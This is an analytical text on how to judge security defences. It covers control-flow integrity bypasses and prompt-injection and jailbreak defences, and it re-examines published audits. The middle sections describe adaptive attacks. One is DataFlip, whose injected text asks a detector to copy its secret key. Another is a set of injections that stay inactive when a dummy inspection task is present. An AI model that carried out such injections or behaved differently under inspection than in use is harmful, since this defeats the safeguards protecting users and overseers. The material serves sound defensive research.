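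The project had other silent faults. If a call to the defence kept failing, the early code recorded the memory as trustworthy, so a broken connection would have looked like a defence that missed an attack. An automated scorer recognised only a few refusal phrases, and 17 of the 52 supposed failures that a person checked were correct refusals worded differently. A third defence blocks text that didn't come from the user, but the dataset doesn't record where text came from and the code assumed that all of it came from the user, so the defence could never block anything. Accuracy in one conversation still differed by 9 points between the runs with and without this defence, which shows that chance alone can produce a difference that large.

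Bhowmik now logs every call and stops the run if one reaches the wrong model. A second check confirms that each defence gave exactly one verdict on every item it should have judged. These checks show that the defence ran, but not that it can recognise an attack. Testing that requires a positive control, which is a run on attacks that the defence should stop, sent through the same channel as the real test. The channel matters because a text-only guard can block a written request even though it can't read a picture.

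## Supposing the algorithm perfect

Once an engineer has checked that an attack stayed within the threat model and that the code followed the specification, the fault must lie in the algorithm or the behavioural assumption. She can then ask whether the same attack would beat an idealised algorithm, a version of the procedure that makes no mistakes. This is a quicker way to learn whether any better algorithm could work than trying them one by one.

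If the attack would still succeed against an idealised algorithm, the behavioural assumption is at fault, because an idealised algorithm is by definition sound and faithfully coded. No better algorithm of that kind can then save the defence. If the idealised algorithm would stop the attack, the real algorithm was at fault. In that case this attack does not refute the assumption, though another may still do so.

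The test is informative only if the idealised algorithm has limits, because a perfect detector of attacks would catch every attack by definition. The idealised algorithm must therefore look for the same feature as the real one and use the same information. For the invented oddness filter, it would be a reader who judges only how odd each part of a message looks, and does so perfectly. This reader would notice a burst of gibberish inside pages of plain prose, so if the gibberish gets past the real filter, the algorithm is at fault. The reader would still let through an attack written as a polite short story. Qi and colleagues ran a similar test on backdoor defences by drawing a boundary with full knowledge of which images were altered.

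### Confining a program to its permitted jumps

A running program constantly jumps from one instruction to another. The code fixes most destinations, but the program reads some from memory. When a function finishes, for example, the program reads a stored return address to get back to where the function was called. In languages such as C, a programming error can let an attacker overwrite memory, including these addresses, and so choose where the program goes next. Modern systems block code that an attacker has written into data memory from running, but the attacker can still string together instructions already in the program.

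Control-flow integrity, which Abadi and colleagues proposed in 2005, confines a program to its permitted jumps. A compiler or analysis tool records these jumps in a control-flow graph. Before each jump to a stored address, a check stops the program if the jump isn't in the graph. The algorithm consists of building the graph and enforcing it. The behavioural assumption is that an attacker has to make a jump that isn't in the graph to do serious harm.

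An exact map is hard to draw, especially without the program's source code, and strict checks can slow a program by 25% to 50%. Designers of practical versions therefore grouped destinations together. One version, bin-CFI, uses only two groups, so a function may return to any instruction that follows a call anywhere in the program. These loose rules still block more than 98% of the places an attacker could otherwise jump to. But Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2014) showed in *Out Of Control* that the rest were enough for a working attack on Internet Explorer 8 that obeyed the strictest of the practical versions they examined.

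Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015) got the same result in *Control-Flow Bending*, using a program of about thirty lines with a deliberate flaw. The coarse policy they tested was stricter than the published policies it represented. It cut the number of possible destinations by 99%, from 1,850,580 to 19,611. It also cut the number of instruction fragments useful to an attacker from 128,929 to 1,462, but the attacker needed only five. Designers had been reporting the percentage of destinations removed as a measure of security, but whether an attack succeeds depends on what remains.

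These attacks used jumps that the program never makes in normal use, so they exposed a fault in the algorithm. Defenders could reasonably answer each one with a more exact map, and several did.

### The strictest possible map

To get out of this cycle, Carlini and colleagues asked what the best possible map would achieve. Let $E^*$ be the set of jumps that occur in at least one innocent run of the program:

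$$E^* = \{(a,b) : \text{some non-malicious run jumps from } a \text{ to } b\}.$$

A static policy checks only where a jump starts and ends, not what the program did earlier. The fully precise static policy permits exactly the jumps in $E^*$. A policy that left out any of these jumps would sometimes stop the program during normal use. So any static policy that leaves the program working permits a set of jumps $E$ with $E^* \subseteq E$, and an attack that uses only jumps in $E^*$ gets past it.

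Nobody knows how to build the fully precise policy, but the test can be run without it. Carlini and colleagues constructed their attacks and then checked by hand that every jump in them also occurs when the program runs normally.

The attacks work mainly by changing data. Under their threat model, the attacker can write anything anywhere in the program's data memory, once. The attacker uses this to alter the inputs of the program's own functions, so that a permitted jump reaches a powerful function with harmful inputs. For example, someone who controls the inputs of the C library's text-formatting function can make it carry out any computation on the program's memory.

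An attacker can also exploit function returns. Programs call the memory allocation function from hundreds of places, and it must be able to return to all of them. A static check doesn't track which call came last, so an attacker can enter the function from one place and return to another. A shadow stack prevents this by keeping a separate, protected record of return addresses, so that each function can return only to where the program called it from.

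The table shows the results for six real programs. The last two columns assume that the attacker has already gained control of memory.

| Program | Did the real bug give control of memory? | Arbitrary code under the ideal policy | Arbitrary code with a shadow stack as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx (web server) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apache (web server) | No | Yes | Yes |
| smbclient (file-sharing client) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
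| Wireshark (network analyser) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xpdf (document viewer) | Not tested | Yes | No |
| MySQL client (database) | Not tested | Yes | No |

Carlini and colleagues conclude that powerful attacks remain possible in five of the six cases. The exception is Apache, where the policy stopped the original bug from giving the attacker control of memory. For Xpdf and the MySQL client, they couldn't reproduce the public exploit and assumed the attacker already controlled memory, so they showed the whole path from a real bug to a takeover in only three programs.

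The shadow stack removed arbitrary code execution in three of the six programs. "No" in the table means that Carlini and colleagues didn't find an attack. For nginx, they also give a reason to think none exists. The processes that handle visitors' requests have no permitted path to the function that launches other programs. An attacker could still read the server's memory and files.

smbclient shows most clearly why a better map can't help. Its purpose is to take commands from a user and pass them to a file server. An attacker who controls its memory can make it send any command, and every jump involved is one the program makes every day.

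Carlini and colleagues conclude that the ideal policy is neither completely broken nor totally secure, which fits the evidence. The claim that every attacker must leave the map is false, and no improvement to the map will make it true. But some bugs in some programs are useless to an attacker who can't leave the map. The result covers only static policies. A shadow stack remembers earlier calls, so it is a different kind of algorithm, and researchers needed another round of attacks to find out whether it would help.

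### What systems enforce now

Current systems use policies much looser than the ideal one. Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues report in *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* (2025) that Android and Windows have adopted control-flow integrity, while Linux and the browsers Chromium and Firefox have made less use of it. Windows lets a call through a stored address reach the start of any valid function. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, also requires the function to have the expected input and output types. Its standard checks generally leave function returns unprotected.

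Houy and colleagues tried LLVM's control-flow integrity checks on public exploits for four known vulnerabilities. The checks blocked two, in the administration tool sudo and the speech synthesiser eSpeak NG, because both exploits corrupted the stored address of a function. They didn't stop the other two. The exploit for Bento4, a video library, crashes the program without redirecting any call, so even checks based on the ideal map would have had no call to reject. Control-flow integrity isn't meant to prevent crashes, so this doesn't count as a break. The fourth exploit makes the library libxmljs treat one kind of object as another where code in several languages meets, and LLVM's checks can't track types across that boundary.

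The overhead of shadow stacks has fallen since 2015. In *PACStack*, Liljestrand, Nyman and colleagues (2019) note that software versions are either slow or vulnerable to an attacker who finds where the shadow stack is kept, whereas hardware support such as Intel's CET adds almost no overhead. Their own design protects return addresses with a chain of cryptographic codes on ARM processors and slows programs by about 3%. Their threat model excludes attacks that change only ordinary data, so an operator needs another defence against those. The exclusion is fair, since the 2015 attacks had already shown how much an attacker can do without making an illegal jump.

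### Detecting injections with a known answer

Known-answer detection is a defence against prompt injection that tries to exploit the tendency of language models to follow instructions hidden in the data they read. Before any outside text reaches the main model, the defence gives the text to a separate detector model, along with an instruction to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the detector's output contains the key, the defence treats the text as clean. If the key is missing, the defence flags the text as contaminated, on the assumption that something in it distracted the detector. An attacker can't realistically guess the key if it is, for example, seven random capital letters, which gives $26^7$ possible keys, or about eight billion.

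Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) built the best-known version, *DataSentinel*, by deliberately training the detector to be easy to distract. They alternated between searching for injections that evade the detector and adjusting the detector to catch them, and they report that the trained detector catches both existing and adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues later broke DataSentinel and 11 other defences.

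Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, wrote down what an ideal detector of this kind would do. Let $g$ be the detector, $s_d$ its own instruction, $k$ the key and $x$ a contaminated text containing the attacker's instruction $s_e$. They state two axioms:

1. The detector ignores its own instruction, so $g(s_d, x) \neq k$.
2. It follows the attacker's instruction, so $g(s_d, x)$ is whatever $s_e$ asks for.

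The axioms are compatible only if $s_e$ asks for something other than the key. But the key is in the same prompt as the attacker's text, so the attacker can ask the detector to copy it without knowing what it is. The designers took the condition for granted because they wrongly assumed that the key appears in the output only if the detector has obeyed its own instruction.

Choudhary and colleagues built an adaptive attack, DataFlip, to exploit this gap. The injected text instructs the model reading it to return the key if its prompt contains one, and otherwise to perform the attacker's task. The detector returns the key, so the defence passes the text as clean. The main model then carries out the attack because its prompt contains no key.

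### Why a better detector misses more

The defence misses a contaminated text whenever the detector's output contains the key, which can happen in two ways. With probability $\epsilon_1$ the detector follows its own instruction despite the injection. With probability $\epsilon_2$ it follows the attacker's instruction, and this produces the key if that is what the attacker asked for. Let $I$ be 1 if the attacker's instruction produces the key and 0 otherwise. Then

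$$\Pr[\text{miss}] = \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 I.$$

An ordinary injection asks for something else, so $I = 0$ and the miss rate is $\epsilon_1$. An adaptive injection makes $I = 1$, and the miss rate becomes $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$.

Training the detector to prefer injected instructions lowers $\epsilon_1$ by raising $\epsilon_2$. Suppose an untrained detector follows its own instruction 30% of the time, the attacker's 60% of the time, and neither 10% of the time. It misses 30% of ordinary injections and 90% of adaptive ones. If training changes the first two figures to 1% and 97%, the detector misses 1% of ordinary injections but 98% of adaptive ones. The detector catches an adaptive injection only when it follows neither instruction, so if that happens with probability $\eta$, the adaptive miss rate is $1 - \eta$.

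A detector that satisfied both axioms perfectly would have $\epsilon_1 = 0$ and $\epsilon_2 = 1$. It would catch every ordinary injection and miss every adaptive one. Because even the idealised algorithm fails, the fault is in the assumption that an injected instruction won't produce the key.

Measurements by Choudhary and colleagues fit this analysis. They tested the published DataSentinel detector with 500 random keys. Their injected text asked for the key and also for a particular closing word, so that the word's presence would show which instruction the detector was following. Both appeared 94.8% of the time, which puts $\epsilon_2$ at about 0.95 for this attack. In a further test with seven kinds of injected task, the detector caught between 1% and 13% of the contaminated texts for six of the tasks. It caught 53.5% for the seventh, summarising, which was the injected task used in its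 training. With the detector in place, the attack succeeded against the main model up to 88% of the time.

Choudhary and colleagues also compared the trained detector with the untuned model it came from. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

| Detector | Clean texts wrongly flagged | Ordinary injections missed | Adaptive injections missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 88% | 2% | 8% |
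| DataSentinel | 0.1% | 0% | 87% |

They conclude that the training made the detector much worse against the adaptive attack. The miss rates do show this, but the untuned model's low miss rate doesn't show that it could recognise attacks, because it also flagged 79% to 100% of clean texts, depending on the task. A detector that flagged 88% of all texts at random would miss 12% of attacks, hardly more than the untuned model's 8%. In the formula, the untuned model's $\eta$ is large because it often fails to repeat the key, whatever the input. Training made the detector usable on clean text and ordinary injections but left it vulnerable to anyone who asks for the key, so neither version is much use against an adaptive attacker.

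### Possible repairs

DataSentinel's designers don't seem to have published a reply or a repair. Choudhary and colleagues consider three obvious repairs and expect all of them to fail.

A designer could add key-stealing injections to the training data. The detector would then have to follow injected instructions in general, except those that make it output the key, and an attacker can word such a request in endless ways. Hiding the wording of the detector's instruction wouldn't help much. The attacker only needs a text that has different effects in the two prompts, and the difference between the prompts is hard to disguise because one has a fixed answer and the other's answer depends on the data.

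The last idea is to test every slice of the incoming text separately, in the hope that one slice contains the malicious request without the part that asks for the key. A text of $n$ tokens has $n(n+1)/2$ contiguous slices, so testing a text of 1,000 tokens would take about 500,000 runs of the detector. The attacker could also write a request that can't be separated cleanly from the part that asks for the key.

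None of these repairs changes the behavioural assumption. Choudhary and colleagues think that a robust detector has to stop following injected instructions altogether, which would make it an ordinary classifier of clean and contaminated text. It would then depend on a different assumption, that malicious text is recognisable.

MELON has a similar weakness. It flags data that leads to the same actions on a dummy task as on the real one. When Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search full knowledge of MELON, it soon found injections that stayed inactive whenever the dummy task was present. Even a flawless comparison of the two runs would have missed these injections, because the actions were different. DataSentinel and MELON both assume that an injection behaves the same way under inspection as in use. Attackers can make that assumption false whenever the target model can distinguish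 inspection from use.

### Detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

An idealised algorithm shows what one attack does to one kind of defence, while a mathematical proof can cover every algorithm of a given kind, including those nobody has invented. The proof's conclusion applies to a real defence only if that defence satisfies the proof's premises.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result of this sort for image classifiers. Two invented claims about CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, illustrate it. One team says its classifier labels 90% of images correctly even if an attacker may change each pixel by up to 4/255. The best result at the time was about 79%, so other researchers would be suspicious. Another team says its detector handles 90% of images when the limit is 8/255, where it may reject an altered image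 instead of labelling it. Tramèr showed that the two claims are equivalent if computing time doesn't matter, although the second sounds more modest because rejecting an image seems easier than recognising it.

A detector here is a classifier that can also answer "reject". It is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either rejects it or gives the right label. The theorem turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

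1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects, search for any image $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector doesn't reject, and use the label of $x'$.

Suppose the attacker has moved the original image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. Then the search in step 2 always has something to find, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. Whatever image $x'$ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

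$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

$x'$ is therefore within $\epsilon$ of the original. The detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the classifier's answer is right. For the same reason, a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\epsilon$.

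The search in step 2 would take far too long for a neural network, so the theorem doesn't give anyone a practical classifier. It doesn't show that robust detection is impossible either, and people's ability to recognise slightly altered pictures suggests that robust classification is possible in principle. The theorem does provide a way to check whether a claim of robust detection is plausible. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be held back by a lack of data, not computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy under attack on the training images, and the difficulty is carrying this over to new images. The constructed classifier needs no more data than the detector did, so a very good detector would amount to a breakthrough in classification, unless slow searches turn out to help in some undiscovered way.

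Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers better than any known at the time. One detector's reported results implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%. Another was said to withstand changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. As with SABRE, the limit was too large for the claim to be true. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later attacks broke many of them.

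For certified defences, which have mathematical guarantees, the theory closely matched practice. A classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255 implies that a slow detector exists with the same accuracy at 8/255, and the best certified detector reached 37%.

The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and it concerns the worst attack within that distance. Defences against small changes to every pixel use such a distance, and they claim worst-case robustness even when their tests don't measure it. The theorem is therefore directly relevant to the premise behind the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017, which is that adversarial images differ from natural ones in some usable way. The premise may still be true, but anyone who relies on it for robust detection is also committed to the claim that robust classification is possible at half the distance.

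Other defences fall outside the proof. An adversarial patch is a sticker-like area that an attacker may alter as much as they like, and its size doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Attackers of language models can usually write any text they want, so no distance limits them. The equivalence can also fail when the system produces text instead of choosing a label. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a 2025 proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that, for some generative tasks, detecting an adversarial input is strictly harder than using extra computing time to correct the output. The proof doesn't show which real tasks are among them.

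### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, set out to prove a limit for language models. They consider a wrapper, a function $D$ that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it. Every prompt $x$ has a danger score $f(x)$, and prompts that score below a threshold $\tau$ are safe. They would like $D$ to have three properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
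- It preserves utility, so $D(x) = x$ for every safe prompt.
- It is complete, so $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for every prompt.

The theorem is that no wrapper has all three properties if the score is also continuous, some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece. The proof is short, and a computer has checked it. Because the space is connected, the safe region has an edge, made up of prompts that score exactly $\tau$ but have safe prompts arbitrarily close to them. The wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and because it is continuous, it must leave the prompts on the edge unchanged too. They therefore still score $\tau$ after the rewrite, when a safe prompt has to score below $\tau$.

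A simple example shows how little this need matter. Let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let each prompt's danger score be the number itself, and let the threshold be 0.5. Take the wrapper

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x < 0.5,\\ 1-x & \text{if } x \ge 0.5.\end{cases}$$

The defence is continuous, leaves safe prompts alone, and turns a prompt with a score of 0.9 into one with a score of 0.1. It fails on a single prompt, which has a score of 0.5 and is only borderline dangerous. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their basic theorem is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is harmless.

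They have a stronger theorem, under which a whole region of prompts stays unsafe. Let $z$ be a prompt on the edge, let $K$ be the most by which the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts, and let $\ell$ be the most by which it changes the score per unit of distance it moves a prompt. Then

$$f(D(x)) \ge f(x) - \ell(K+1)\,d(x,z).$$

If the danger score rises from the edge faster than $\ell(K+1)$ per unit of distance, the wrapper can't bring it back below the threshold. But this condition may not hold for a particular model and wrapper. In the example above, $\ell$ and $K$ are both 1, so the score would have to rise at a rate above 2, but it rises at a rate of only 1.

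Most real defences don't satisfy the theorem's premises. A filter that blocks any prompt scoring above a cut-off isn't continuous, because two nearly identical prompts can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Bhatt and colleagues name input classifiers among the defences that motivate their work, but their list of exceptions includes blocklists, discrete classifiers and systems that may reject a prompt. It also includes safety training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters and human review. The theorem also doesn't cover defences that limit what an agent can do instead of rewriting what it reads.

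Connectedness is also a problem, because prompts are made of separate tokens and no prompt lies halfway between two that differ by one token. Bhatt and colleagues respond that any finite set of measured danger scores extends to a continuous function on a connected space that fills the gaps between prompts, and the theorem holds there. However, the edge prompt that the theorem guarantees may lie in one of those gaps, where it corresponds to no text that anyone could type.

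They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, which avoids this difficulty but has a much weaker conclusion. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts alone and makes every prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces every attack with the same harmless message does this. Bhatt and colleagues agree that merging prompts in this way is how such a defence works and not a failure.

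Their experiments show how much depends on continuity. They sorted test prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, into a 25-by-25 grid. The prompts filled 82 cells, 66 of which were unsafe. A discontinuous defence left 55 cells unsafe when it could move a prompt by one cell, three when it could move it by five, and none when it could move it by eight. To test the stronger theorem, they built a smooth defence, and all three cells that the theorem predicted would stay unsafe did. But that defence moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which danger falls fastest, so it did little to make them safer.

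The Defense Trilemma therefore can't explain why filters failed in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, whose attacks got past every detector they evaluated, even several combined. Those filters block prompts outright, so the theorem doesn't rule out a better filter that would succeed. Whether one could depends on how much malicious and innocent texts overlap in the features a filter can detect, which researchers have to measure.

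## Measuring the behavioural assumption directly

Researchers can measure how much malicious and innocent prompts differ in the features a defence uses. Pratap and colleagues did this for six jailbreak defences, following the same four steps for each.

1. Extract the assumption. If the designers proved a theorem, the auditor takes the theorem's stated condition. If they didn't, the auditor reconstructs the assumption from their explanation of the method.
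2. Ask whether the attack can satisfy it. A defence may assume, for example, that an attack is a short string at the end of a plainly harmful request. A role-play story has no such string.
3. Predict, before looking at any data, what the results should look like if the assumption is false.
4. Run the attacks and compare the results with the prediction.

The attacks were 100 prompts, many of them role-plays, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, taken from more than 40 public sources. Pratap and colleagues call a prompt semantic if it is fluent prose and contains no compact string whose removal would stop the attack from working. The second condition rules out the string in step 2, so for that defence the step is true by definition. It's less clear that every prompt fits the definition, because one family of attacks works by changing the opening instruction, which can be removed.

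The study ran the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using default settings on one workstation. An automated judge decided which attacks had succeeded, and three people checked a sample of its verdicts. The attackers didn't adapt to the defences. The study produced 13,800 records, of which 6,000 were conversations observed by the monitor.

| Defence | What it does | Predicted result if its assumption is false |
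|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Votes over randomly altered copies of the prompt | Attack success at or above the undefended rate, however many copies |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes words from the end and runs a filter on each shortened version | The same attack success at every depth, and one verdict for all versions of a prompt |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | Almost no detections at any threshold |
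| Self-denoised smoothing | Hides some words, has the model fill them in, and votes | Results that follow the model's own behaviour, plus noise |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewords the prompt several times and votes | Attack success at or above the undefended rate, with near-unanimous votes |
| Sequential monitor | Scores a conversation after every turn | Alarms that are rare, late or no better than chance |

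### Why the prediction comes first

A prediction written down before the results are known can turn out to be wrong. An auditor who has already seen the results can fit almost any of them to a favourite explanation. For example, if attack success under SmoothLLM had fallen slightly, the auditor could say that the assumption had partly failed, and if attack success had risen, that the assumption had failed badly.

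In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) made this commitment part of an automated search for weaknesses in AI coding agents. One language model writes a hypothesis about why an agent might fail, including the condition that makes the failure possible and a falsifier (an observation that would refute the hypothesis). A second model then writes an attack. A third compares the log of the attack with the hypothesis and labels the hypothesis confirmed, falsified or inconclusive.

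A successful attack isn't enough for confirmation. Suppose the hypothesis is that the agent accepts a claim of ownership without checking it. If the log shows that the agent did check, the hypothesis is false even if the attack worked, because it must have worked for some other reason. The system keeps a hypothesis only after at least three confirmations, one of them from a successful attack, and only if

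$$\frac{c+1}{n+2} \ge 0.6,$$

where $c$ is the number of confirmations in $n$ conclusive tests. Three confirmations out of four pass, with a score of 0.67. Three out of five don't, with 0.57.

When Mao and colleagues removed the falsifier, attacks built from the surviving hypotheses did worse on new tasks in all six combinations of agent and benchmark, by 13.4 points on average. They also removed a component that periodically criticises the hypotheses. In one setting, this hardly changed the success rate during the search (74.0% to 72.5%) but lowered it on new tasks by 17.8 points. An explanation can therefore fit the cases that produced it and still generalise poorly. These experiments measure whether hypotheses are useful to an attacker, which is only indirect evidence that they are true. The verdicts also come from a language model.

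Committing to a prediction doesn't help if a rival explanation predicts the same result. Pratap and colleagues wrote down what a false assumption would produce, but not what a bug, a weak filter or a change in the model's behaviour between runs would produce. In several cases, the results would be the same.

### Two informative models out of six

The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, for the five defences tested on single prompts.

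| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Perplexity filter | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 52 | 28 | 62.5 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 11 | 36 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 11.5 | 10.7 | 16.0 |

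Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so a low attack success rate on those models doesn't show that a defence works. All 80 successful undefended attacks were on the other two models, Granite and Phi-4, which therefore provide nearly all the evidence about whether the defences help.

SmoothLLM's average rises by only 1.8 points, but this average combines a rise of 14 points on Phi-4, a fall of 7 on Granite and small or no changes elsewhere. Pratap and colleagues point out that 11 of the 30 defended rates are above the undefended rate for the same model, and conclude that defences sometimes make models less safe. But 20 of the 30 come from models whose undefended rate was zero and so could not fall. On the other two models, Granite and Phi-4, the rate rose in four cases and fell in six.

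Their conclusion that the choice of model matters more than the choice of defence is better supported. For single prompts, an operator would have been safer using any of the four resistant models with no defence than using Granite or Phi-4 with any of the five defences.

### SmoothLLM and a filter that never fired

The prediction for SmoothLLM was that $\alpha$, the chance that one altered copy defeats the attack, would be close to zero for fluent prompts. The vote would then return whatever the undefended model does. The results are compatible with this but don't test it closely. On Granite, the difference between 56% and 49% has a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 7, so the results don't rule out a useful benefit. Pratap and colleagues also used ten copies throughout, although the prediction covers any number. A direct test would count how many of the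 ten altered copies still succeed for each attack that beats the undefended model, but they report only the outcome of the vote.

The 14-point rise on Phi-4 is their most striking result, and they attribute it to the altered characters. If $\alpha$ were zero and nothing else had changed, the rate would have stayed near 24%. By their test, a difference this large would occur about 3% of the time if the defence had no effect. But there were ten comparisons on the two vulnerable models. If these are independent and no defence has any effect, the chance of at least one result this unusual is about a quarter.

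The perplexity filter result gives a stronger reason for doubt. The filter never fired, so it left the system unchanged and Phi-4's rate should have stayed at about 24%, but the recorded rate is 11%. If we treat that as 11 prompts out of 100, the same test shows that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 1.6% of the time. The drop is therefore slightly better evidence of a real change than the rise attributed to SmoothLLM, even though the filter did nothing.

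Pratap and colleagues mention that a second rule in the filter, based on token ratios, filtered another 803 records. If "filtered" means blocked, the rule may have stopped some attacks on Phi-4, but then it's misleading to say that the filter was silent. If the rule blocked nothing, two runs of what was in effect the same system differed by 13 points, so a difference of 14 needs no special explanation. Neither reading explains why Gemma's rate rose from 0% to 5% behind a filter that can only block.

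The vote could also raise the rate even if altering the characters had no effect. The undefended figure comes from one answer per prompt, while SmoothLLM takes a majority vote over ten. A prompt that works on 75% of single tries wins a vote of ten 92% of the time. Under SmoothLLM's rule, the vote could raise a 24% rate to just under 30% at most, so it might explain part of the rise.

An engineer could separate these causes with little extra compute. Repeating the undefended run a few times would show how much Phi-4's rate varies on its own. Running SmoothLLM with no characters altered would show the effect of the vote alone. Pratap and colleagues also predict from their explanation, but haven't tested, that altering more characters should raise the attack success rate further on models that are only just refusing.

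The perplexity filter still fails as a defence against fluent attacks. The evidence is strongest in this case because the auditors could compute the assumed property directly from the text instead of inferring it from attack success.

### A flat line with more than one explanation

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, designed Erase-and-Check for suffix attacks such as GCG. The procedure runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any version, Erase-and-Check flags the prompt. When the added string $s$ has at most $d$ tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request $P$, so

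$$\Pr[\text{Erase-and-Check flags } P+s] \;\ge\; \Pr[\text{the filter flags } P].$$

This certificate holds for every possible string of that length, and an engineer can calculate it without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues found that Llama 2, used as the filter, flagged 92% of plainly harmful requests. Erase-and-Check is therefore guaranteed to catch at least that share, on average, when an attacker adds up to 20 tokens. It also let through 97% of harmless prompts.

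Pratap and colleagues predicted that if the assumption was false, attack success would be the same at every deletion depth. It was 13.2% whether they deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt (50% is nearly 200 tokens on average). In all 1,800 records, the filter also gave every version of a prompt the same verdict. They conclude that the harmful content is spread through the whole prompt, so no deletion can isolate it.

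An erasure step that does nothing, or a filter too weak to recognise a harmful request in any form, would give the same flat line. A positive control could tell these explanations apart. The table shows the result expected under each if the control uses plain requests with added strings that fool the filter when nothing is deleted.

| Explanation | Fluent attacks | Plain request alone | Plain request with an added string |
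|---|---|---|---|
| The assumption is false for fluent attacks | Flat | Flagged | Flagged once the deletions cover the string |
| The erasure step does nothing | Flat | Flagged | Missed at every depth |
| The filter is too weak | Flat | Missed | Missed at every depth |

Pratap and colleagues report no such run, so their data don't exclude the second and third explanations. A successful control would look like Kumar and colleagues' result, in which a faster variant that checks a random 30% of the shortened versions still detected more than 90% of GCG attacks. But that result only shows that Kumar and colleagues' code worked, so the auditors have to run the control on their own copy.

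The audit's numbers give reasons to want one. Within each record, the filter gave every version of the prompt the same verdict, even when half the text was gone. This is surprising, because a real filter should have a few borderline cases, but it would happen automatically if the code checked only one shortened version per record. The filter found every version unsafe in 283 records, which is also odd. Since 283 isn't a multiple of three, at least one prompt got different verdicts at different depths. That shouldn't happen if the deeper runs repeat the checks of the shallower ones, unless the filter's answers vary from run to run.

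The bigger problem is that Pratap and colleagues count 91 of those 283 records as successful jailbreaks that the defence missed. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, Erase-and-Check must flag a prompt if every version of it is unsafe. Either "unsafe" means something else in Pratap and colleagues' records, or their code doesn't follow the published rule. If the defence actually caught all 91, attack success would be 8.1% instead of 13.2%.

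DeepSeek's result also points to a fault in the test. Erase-and-Check only blocks prompts, so it can't make an attack succeed that would otherwise fail. Yet DeepSeek refused all 100 prompts without the defence and answered 11 of them with it. If the two runs had differed only by chance, eleven changes in the same direction would occur roughly once in a thousand times. Something other than the defence must have changed between the runs. Until somebody finds out what, small differences from the undefended rate anywhere in the table are hard to interpret.

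The assumption may well be false for role-play attacks, since it's hard to see how deleting closing words could leave a plain request. That argument comes from reading the prompts in step 2, and the measurements add little to it. Even if the assumption is false, the filter is partly at fault, because Erase-and-Check also runs it on the complete prompt, and a filter that recognised harmful role-plays would have caught them there.

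### Two defences that rewrite the prompt

Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the words, has the same model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven reconstructions. Pratap and colleagues predicted that the model would rebuild the attack, because the visible part of a role-play largely determines the rest. On Phi-4 the attack success rate rose from 24% to 36%, which could be chance. On Granite it fell from 56% to 28%, which almost certainly wasn't chance alone. This drop is the largest change from an undefended rate in the single-prompt results, twice the size of SmoothLLM's effect on Phi-4. It goes against the prediction, because Granite should have kept answering the attacks if the reconstructions had restored them faithfully.

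Pratap and colleagues suggest that the fall occurred because the gaps sometimes removed enough of the role-play to help. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result, and adding it lets the theory explain both a rise and a fall. They could test it by comparing the reconstructed prompts with the originals.

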